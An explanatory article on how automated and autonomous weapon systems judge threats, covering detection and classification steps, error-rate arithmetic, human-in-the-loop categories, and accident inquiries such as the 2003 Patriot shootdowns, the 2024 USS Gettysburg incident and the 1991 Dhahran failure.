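# How reliably autonomous systems judge threats when a mistake can kill

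## What does it mean for a machine to judge that something is a threat?

Automated threat assessment means using a computer to judge whether an aircraft, vehicle, person or signal is dangerous. Air-defence crews have relied on it for decades, because an incoming missile can leave them only seconds to respond. Militaries now also build it into drones and software that proposes targets to commanders. Some schools and other public buildings use a civilian version that scans camera images for guns.

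The system outputs a threat estimate, which may be a yes or no but is more often a score or a probability. This estimate can lead to an engagement, the military term for using force against a selected target. A false engagement occurs when the system mistakes something harmless for a threat and force follows.

A radar measures range, bearing and speed, and a camera records light, but no sensor measures danger. An autonomous system has to infer from these measurements that something is a threat, and it does this in several steps that can fail independently.

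### From the sensor to the weapon

When an aircraft flies towards a warship in a narrow strait, the ship's radar first has to detect it, which means separating its echo from noise and from reflections off the waves. A low-flying jet can disappear among those reflections, and a flock of birds can produce a track where there is no aircraft. Next the system classifies the object as an airliner, a fighter, a helicopter or a missile, mostly from its speed, height, echo size and radio emissions. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles.

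The third step is to identify the aircraft as friendly, neutral or hostile. Warships send a coded radio query, and the transponder of a friendly military aircraft replies with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since airliners do not carry the military codes and a friendly transponder may be broken.

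The next step is to judge intent. A fighter from an unfriendly air force may be about to attack a ship, or it may be on patrol or coming for a look before turning back. There is little evidence to judge by: the fighter's heading, whether it is descending, whether its radar has locked onto the ship, and whether the pilot answers radio warnings. The decision to fire, warn or wait comes only after this judgment. When a system gathers more evidence or passes the case to a person instead of deciding, engineers call it abstention.

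Suppose a system correctly detects a fighter and identifies it as belonging to an unfriendly state. The fighter is flying toward a ship only because the ship lies between it and its home airfield. If the system treats "hostile fighter, closing fast" as a threat, its threat estimate will be wrong even though its classification is correct. A system can also miss a real threat after a correct classification, as when it identifies an airliner that has a hijacker at the controls.

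The scope for this error depends on the target. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes how Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, uses radar to find and identify objects, then decides whether each one is a viable target from properties such as direction and speed. Those two measurements are nearly enough to judge an unguided rocket, because it has no pilot who might turn away and its path largely determines where it will land. They are much less useful for judging a crewed aircraft, and less useful still for judging a man walking towards a checkpoint.

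Most published research covers only the early part of the chain. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) lists the stages of automatic target recognition, the field that develops software to find and identify targets in sensor images, as filtering, detection, segmentation, feature selection, classification, prioritisation and the choice of an aimpoint. Convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from thousands of labelled pictures, now locate and classify objects together. For each object, such a network outputs a box around it, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is meant to express how likely it is that the box contains a relevant target, but detections scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten only if the network is well calibrated. The score does not reflect allegiance or intent, unless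 the people who labelled the training pictures somehow built these into the labels.

After a system judges that something is a threat, it still has to aim, and its shot can miss even when it has recognised the target correctly. Karlson and colleagues fed a detector's output to a simulated gun turret that aimed at stationary targets 500 to 3,000 metres away. They measured the distance between the centre of the detector's box and the centre of the true box, and concluded that the detector was a significant source of error for the targeting system.

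### Four outcomes and four rates

If the threat estimate is reduced to an alarm that either sounds or does not, there are four possible outcomes for each object the system observes. The counts below are made up and assume 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real threats.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 false positives (false alarms) | 855 true negatives | 900 |
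| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless objects that set off the alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of real threats that do not set it off, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of real threats the system catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

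People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The 45 false positives in this table affect both. A third of the alarms are wrong even though the false positive rate is 5%, which can be misread as meaning that 95% of alarms are right. The size of the gap depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that really are threats, which is 10% here. The 45 false positives are also the most false engagements that could occur in this group, and how many do occur depends on the steps between the alarm and the use of the weapon.

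If a system outputs a score, somebody has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Raising the threshold either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged, because a stricter test catches no additional threats. Precision usually rises, but Karlson and colleagues point out that it can also fall, because it is the ratio of correct detections to all detections, and both numbers change with the threshold.

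The figures in the research literature are harder to interpret than the table suggests, partly because of how studies treat harmless objects. Karlson and colleagues define a true positive as a correct detection of an object that human annotators marked in the image, a false negative as a marked object that the detector missed, and a false positive as any other detection. They define no true negative, and it is hard to see how they could for a detector that searches whole images, since a field or a stretch of sky does not contain a countable number of non-tanks. A paper on a detector may therefore report precision and recall but not the false positive rate a ship's crew would want, which is the share of harmless aircraft that would set off an alarm.

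A detection counts as "correct" only if the detector's box overlaps the true box well enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. On a dataset that Karlson and colleagues label UAV (for uncrewed aerial vehicle), the same detector's average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell from 90.74% to 76.21% when they raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.75. Many of the extra "false positives" at the stricter setting must have been real objects with badly placed boxes. Such errors matter for aiming but hardly at all for judging whether the object was a threat.

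### Rules, recognisers and language models

Very different kinds of software can produce the estimate. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision support systems, which process data to help a commander decide, back to the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. A rule for the warship might mark an aircraft as hostile if it is closing, is faster than a set speed and does not answer the coded query. An investigator can read such a rule afterwards and see exactly why the alarm sounded. But the rule can fail in cases its writers did not foresee, such as a friendly jet with a dead transponder.

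Trained recognisers learn from examples instead of following a handwritten rule. Developers show a network large numbers of labelled images, or radar, sound or thermal recordings, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. This works for things nobody can describe in rules, such as what a tank looks like from above under a net. But there is no written criterion to inspect, and a network that performs well on the training material may fail in a different landscape or season, or with a different camera.

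Language models, which learn from text and produce text, are the newest systems in this field. According to Wood and colleagues, vendors advertise them for briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations. In that role, a language model works only from what other components or people have already reported, and its summary can read just as smoothly when one of those reports is false.

In practice the three are combined. MetaConstellation, a platform from the US data company Palantir, gathers data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Wood and colleagues describe image models that detect and track vehicles and structures, and language-processing models that search text for hostile actors and their intent. Palantir says users can also set fixed rules that trigger a notification and ask the system questions in plain English. A wrong warning could start in any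 of these parts. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not transfer to another, and the same is true of praise. An error rate from tests of an image recogniser is no evidence about software that infers intent from intercepted phone calls.

### Who or what makes the final decision

How dangerous a threat estimate is depends on what has to happen before force is used. Some systems only recommend, and a person must approve each engagement (human in the loop), so a false positive kills someone only if a person accepts it. Others act unless a person stops them (human on the loop), so a false positive is enough to kill someone if nobody intervenes in time. A third group selects and engages targets without any human intervention after activation (human out of the loop), so a false positive is enough by itself.

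The boundaries between these categories are less firm than the terms suggest. *Warfare* classes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in a given area as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off, because once active the gun both selects and engages targets. It acknowledges that the difference is one of degree. It also puts Iron Dome and Phalanx, the US Navy's automatic ship-defence gun, in the out-of-the-loop group. Both may allow human control, but no person can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed, so an off switch is a poor safeguard against a false alarm.

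Autonomy in this sense is also separate from artificial intelligence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI, and that the pilot of a remotely operated drone may make every decision about force. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

### Where such systems stand in late 2026

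The most discussed case is a test that Ukrainian forces reportedly carried out near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024, and that became public only in June 2026. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian news site Главком retells it from New Scientist in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called Terminator mode, in which they were meant to destroy whatever their recognition software picked out in a set area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

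Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. If the account is true, this is the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons to kill people in combat. A 2021 UN report described a possible earlier case involving the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

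Of the steps described above, the drones near Bakhmut performed only the first two, detection and classification. Whoever drew the boundary of the search area settled allegiance and intent before take-off, since anything the software recognised inside it counted as a threat. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The law of war obliges an attacker to verify that a target is lawful, but no person could check any individual target before the strike. The test also yields no error rate, because without video of the attack nobody can say which soldiers the drones did not attack or whether they struck anything by mistake.

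Castellanos-Jankiewicz compares it with a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without a link to the operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. By that account, a flight failure caused the deaths, and no software had judged the victims to be a threat.

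Declared policy still keeps a person in the decision. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, requires a human only at the last step, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June. He also says, according to Главком, that the Ukrainian government is talking to defence companies about loosening its restrictions. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without settling what is appropriate. Bloomberg journalists reviewed a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their report. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in which the person would supervise rather than approve. A Pentagon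 official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

No international treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under a UN agreement, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, its member states gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

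## What has gone wrong when machines judged threats?

Official inquiries into accidents are the best public record of how threat judgements fail. Investigators can compare a computer's logs with the crew's memories and the wreckage, and work out which step went wrong. Governments tend to open such inquiries after losing their own people or aircraft, so much of the record concerns friendly fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

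Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, a computer control station and missile launchers. The Army first wanted it to shoot down aircraft, but it later gained the ability to intercept missiles and became more automated as its tasks grew. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, about 60 Patriot batteries were guarding coalition forces against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

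On the night of 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's screen indicated a missile coming directly at the crew. They sent the coded friend-or-foe query, received no reply and fired. The interceptor killed both men in the aircraft, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*). Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and that no single cause was to blame.

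The board criticized the Patriot software for defining a missile too loosely. Its classification criteria, written into the system before the war began, covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A jet starting its descent also fit them, so the computer misclassified it. Much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been safer.

A friend-or-foe reply could still have saved the aircraft. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Crews had procedures for flying with a failed transponder, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. Coalition aircraft also replied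 to a simpler, unencrypted query, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board listed this as a contributory factor, although the codes might have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power.

The crew's check was also weaker than it looked, because the Patriot computer already counted the lack of a friend-or-foe reply among the signs of a hostile missile. When the crew queried the track and got no reply, they were seeing the same evidence again. They needed a different source, such as battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with the wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft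 with a broken transponder.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats and included little on identifying false alarms. The board believed that if this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

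Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, argues that automation and its speed alone were probably sufficient to cause the shootdown. The board's findings don't support so strong a claim. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, so the software's error depended on a fault in another country's aircraft. Once that fault occurred, however, the automation left little to prevent a launch.

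In early April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The computer mistook the jet for a ballistic missile and recommended that the operator fire. The operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research institute, quoted by Brookings.

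In a third incident, a false positive by a machine led to one by a person. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system wrongly tracked another US fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response, believing the battery was an enemy one.

### Why the Patriot errors were likely to happen

The Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Its task force cautioned that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes, but it was much more confident about the conditions that had made the incidents possible.

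The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. The task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis warships are supposed to exchange data and match radar tracks that belong to the same aircraft, but in Iraq the communication links and track-matching software were inadequate, and a battery could be "very much alone".

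Patriot's procedures were also poorly suited to this war. They were largely automatic because the designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow human decision could be fatal. Over 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and with so many observations even a very improbable error was likely to occur.

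The task force nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The system was automated so that it could respond quickly, but that speed also left no time for a second look at the Tornado. A change that slowed the crews down would have had to be weighed against the missiles they might then miss.

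The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, and the Army later changed its rules. By about 2020, Army doctrine allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, Brookings reports. In this mode the computer still detects and tracks the target, but a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, the operator may choose automatic mode, and typically does.

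This rule probably would not have saved the three men who died in 2003, because it applies only to tracks that the system has classed as aircraft, and the system had classed their jets as missiles. A person also approved the launch in both cases, so requiring a person's approval would have helped only if that person had better evidence or more time. Experiments also give little reason to think that people monitor automatic systems well.

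### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Twenty-one years later, a US warship also mistook friendly jets for missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the Iran-backed group in Yemen. It carried Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks air and sea traffic and controls the ship's weapons. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, after a Houthi attack, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier.

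The first crew watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later pulled both from the water alive. The second missile followed the other jet until the missile's motor burned out, then passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

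TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both jets it fired on had earlier been tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigation describes a combination of equipment and crew failures, and neither outlet attributes the mistake to the Aegis software alone or to one sailor at a console.

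Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly: the friend-or-foe query and Link 16, a data network through which aircraft and ships report their positions. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. The friend-or-foe system had failed on and off during the deployment. It sometimes displayed out-of-date returns and sometimes did not match its replies to the tracks that the ship shared with other units. The sailors on watch did not know that it was not working, and this may have been worse than the fault itself, because if they had known, they could have disregarded a missing reply.

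Other sources of information were also poor that night. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on deck, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. People on the cruiser believed that the carrier had already recovered all its aircraft, so they expected no more of them in the air, and a fast object approaching the ships looked like another Houthi missile. The cruiser had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes.

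By the time someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the strike group's lawyer had noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. The battle watch captain, an officer whose job included relaying cease-fire orders, still gave none for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have stopped the second, but the delay was more dangerous for the aircraft still in the air.

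The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The U.S. Navy's summary attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors who would challenge a bad decision. But replacing one captain could not have fixed the friend-or-foe software problem, which Navy officers told reporters affected ships across the fleet, according to TWZ. They also said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

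This resembles what happened in 2003. The Defense Science Board had warned about unreliable friend-or-foe signals and poor data sharing, and had named Aegis as one of the affected systems. In both years, the people firing were expecting missiles, and the aircraft they hit were returning to land.

### Crews who misread the machine, or doubted it

In the worst of these disasters, the initial data were largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship like Gettysburg, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings, received no answer and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

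A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty recovered the ship's data tapes. The Aegis system had recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and speeding up, and one had associated it with a military code. Fogarty concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted later readings to fit. The sensor worked, but people misidentified the aircraft and misjudged its intent.

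The design of the consoles was still part of the problem. They gave the correct altitude as a number but did not show directly whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to work that out by comparing successive readings in the middle of a gun battle, which a frightened crew could get wrong.

In September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellite system reported with high confidence that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the system's command centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors, and ground radars never detected any missiles.

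The evidence for this case is weaker, because much of the story comes from interviews Petrov gave years later and the Soviet Union published no inquiry. Other officers and sensors also stood between his report and a launch, so we can't conclude that his decision alone prevented a nuclear war. But his reasoning illustrates what the Patriot crews lacked. He could compare the alarm with an idea of a real attack that did not come from the satellite, while the crew facing the Tornado had only an instruction to trust the symbol on their screen.

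### Dangers that the software missed

Equally mundane faults can cause a system to miss a real threat. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was there to stop such missiles, but it did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

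After Patriot's radar first detects a possible missile, the software predicts where the missile should be next and searches that small region of the sky. If the radar finds an object there, the system confirms the track. The prediction depends on an accurate clock. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, the number system computers use, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer cut the number short, which introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth it counted.

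The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying the two figures gives

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The software searched the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and did not track the missile. The radar had picked up a real threat, but the system discarded it at the detection stage, so nobody had an alarm to question.

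The Army already knew about the problem. Israeli users had reported that accuracy declined when a battery ran for many hours, and programmers had written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would also have reset the error, but a message warning batteries about "very long run times" did not specify how long was too long. An accurate clock would have given the Patriot a chance to destroy the missile, though nobody can know whether it would have succeeded.

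A defence against false alarms can itself make a system miss a real danger, as a civilian case shows. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software had to recognise that the car was about to hit her, not that she posed a threat to anybody. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software failed.

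The Uber car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it changed the classification it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It did not judge a collision imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even then it did not brake, because Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay. Earlier versions had reacted to hazards that were not there, and unnecessary sudden braking is also dangerous. The delay was meant to give the software time to confirm the danger or the human operator time to take over, but the operator was looking at her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was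 driving.

The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. The delay alone may not have decided the outcome, because there was already little time left to stop. But it left less margin for the software's earlier mistakes, and it relied on the operator to be alert at a time when the operator was not looking.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

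A Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48. The attack belongs in this record only with reservations. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the newspaper's evidence in some detail.

The physical evidence mostly concerns the drone's equipment. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this drone and from other Russian drones of the same type, called Molniya. The drones had video cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two Molniya drones with these computers and photographed the computer in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three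 people does not appear in their article.

Ukrainian officials also said that the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. They said experts found terrain images on it, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise.

The rest is inference, some of it strong. A drone with no antenna almost certainly had no person steering it at the end. That does not prove that software chose a target, because a drone could follow stored terrain images to a fixed point without recognising anything. The claim of autonomous targeting therefore rests largely on the code, and the people who described it belong to one side of the war, though they may well be right. Investigators believe that an operator chose the petrol station and left the drone to select an object there, "most likely" propane tanks, according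 to Digital Trends. In the account where operators had programmed the tanks as the target, people made the final selection instead.

The Insider also attributes the explosion to the drone's failure to get round a building, so the deaths do not count as a false positive by the recognition software. The case is evidence of what can happen when nobody can call off an attack, however accurate the software's threat estimates are. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) rightly presents the claim that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop as what experts believe.

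### What accident reports leave out

None of these inquiries gives an error rate. An investigation starts from one mistake, but a rate also requires the number of times the system could have made it. The Defense Science Board came closest to supplying that number. By its figures, Patriot crews in Iraq engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of those engagements were mistaken. The same two errors amount to about one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 sorties. A critic could cite the first rate and a manufacturer the second. Both are inexact. The sortie rate, for example, includes flights that passed no Patriot battery and counts flights that passed several only once.

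Near misses are also mostly absent from the record. If the crew facing the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft, and its pilot might have landed without learning that the system had classified it as a threat. The third Super Hornet that Gettysburg targeted came to light because investigators were already looking into the loss of the first. Without a shootdown that night, the incident probably would not have been recorded, let alone published.

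Causes are hard to weigh from accident reports alone. Friend-or-foe failures appear in both the Patriot and Gettysburg investigations, which suggests that they are dangerous, but Gettysburg's system had been failing for weeks without anyone firing on a friendly jet. To work out how much a failure raises the risk, an analyst would need to know how often the same failure occurred on uneventful days. Accident reports can still show that a particular sequence of events can lead to disaster and is worth preventing.

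Governments also withhold part of what they learn. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its Gettysburg investigation, including those on accountability.

The mistakes in the best-documented cases were also unusually easy to notice and investigate. The Tornado carried a flight recorder, its air force knew it was missing, and its government was entitled to ask an ally for answers. When a drone mistakes a person on the ground for a soldier, there may be no recording, no institution looking for the person and no government entitled to answers, and the attackers may count the body as an enemy.

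## How much is an alarm worth when real threats are rare?

In Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged. When harmless traffic outnumbers threats by that much, most alarms can be false even if the system rarely misjudges an aircraft. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the exact share of alarms that are false.

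### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a radar is following 4,001 tracks, one of them hostile. The system sounds an alarm for 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. These rates are hypothetical, but the ratio of harmless to hostile tracks is about the same as it was over Iraq.

An alarm can come about in two ways: the track is hostile and the system catches it, or the track is harmless and the system errs. Precision is the probability of a correct alarm divided by the probability of any alarm:

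precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate here is 1 in 4,001. Multiplying every term by 4,001 turns the probabilities into expected numbers of alarms, which are easier to follow. On average the system raises 0.99 correct alarms and 40 false ones (1% of 4,000), so

precision = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 40) ≈ 2.4%.

The system detects 99% of threats, but only about one in 40 of its alarms in this traffic is real. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot at about 40 harmless aircraft for each enemy.

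Better detection would hardly improve precision. Even if the system caught every threat, precision would still be 1 in 41, or 2.4%. A large improvement requires a much lower false positive rate. To reach 90% precision, the system can raise only one false alarm for every nine correct ones, or 0.99 ÷ 9 = 0.11 false alarms among 4,000 harmless tracks. That is a false positive rate of 0.00275%, or one false alarm in about 36,000 harmless tracks.

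The same result is easier to see in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given track is hostile are 1 to 4,000. An alarm is 99 times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one (99% ÷ 1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 40. The alarm is strong evidence, but the track is still probably harmless. Statisticians call the multiplier of 99 the likelihood ratio, and it depends on the system, while the starting odds depend on the traffic.

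### The same system in a different sky

In a heavy missile attack with 2,000 hostile tracks and 2,000 harmless ones, the same system, with its software and threshold unchanged, raises 1,980 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so its precision is 99%. A designer preparing for that attack could sensibly tell crews to trust the alarm and fire at once, but crews who did the same when hostile tracks were rare would mostly be firing at harmless tracks.

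The Defense Science Board found that Patriot crews in Iraq were in roughly this position. The real system must have been far more accurate than the one in the example, since a 1% error rate would have produced about 410 false alarms in 41,000 sorties, and the crews fired on only two friendly aircraft. But they faced so few incoming missiles that those two errors made up a large share of their engagements.

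An average over a whole war can also mislead, because the odds that a track is hostile change by the hour. An unknown fast track may well be hostile during a missile salvo but probably isn't half an hour later, when a strike force is coming home. Somebody has to estimate these starting odds from flight schedules, intelligence and recent events, because the radar return alone doesn't provide them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes a formal model for doing this in a developing crisis. The model uses new intelligence signals to update the probabilities of several possible threat states, then projects them forward using beliefs about how crises unfold.

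Such estimates can also be wrong, as when people aboard USS Gettysburg believed that no friendly aircraft were still in the air.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the crew adds a second sensor with the same error rates and treats a track as a threat only if both sensors sound an alarm. If their errors are independent, a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Both then err on 1% of 1% of harmless tracks, which is 0.4 tracks out of 4,000. They both catch the hostile track 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so

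precision = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.4) ≈ 71%.

The second alarm has multiplied the odds by another 99, but requiring it has also doubled the chance of missing the hostile track, from 1% to 2%.

This gain depends almost entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose half of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a fault in shared software. About 20 harmless tracks will then set off both sensors, and precision will be only about 5%. When the first sensor raises a false alarm, the second has about a 50% chance of raising one too, so a second alarm only doubles the odds that the threat is real.

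| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Harmless tracks that set off both sensors | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 71% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 18% |
| 50% | 20 | 5% |
| All | 40 | 2.4% |

Even a 1% overlap in their errors noticeably reduces the benefit of adding a second sensor. Independent sensors so rarely make the same mistake that a few shared errors are enough to double the number of times both are wrong. The benefit is also hard to predict, because a 1% overlap is easy to miss in testing.

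In the last row, the second sensor adds nothing, so checking it is equivalent to reading the first one twice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did something similar when it queried the aircraft again and counted the same missing reply as new evidence. Communications networks can also make one report look like two. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the US military's 2011 instructions for missile warning. The network sends each sensor report by a fast route and again by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a computer at the receiving end has to delete the duplicate.

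### Satellites and radars

Nuclear early warning is the best-known use of independent evidence. US infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, both must confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons. For example, sunlight on high clouds caused a false alarm from a Soviet satellite in 1983, but it would not produce a missile track on radar.

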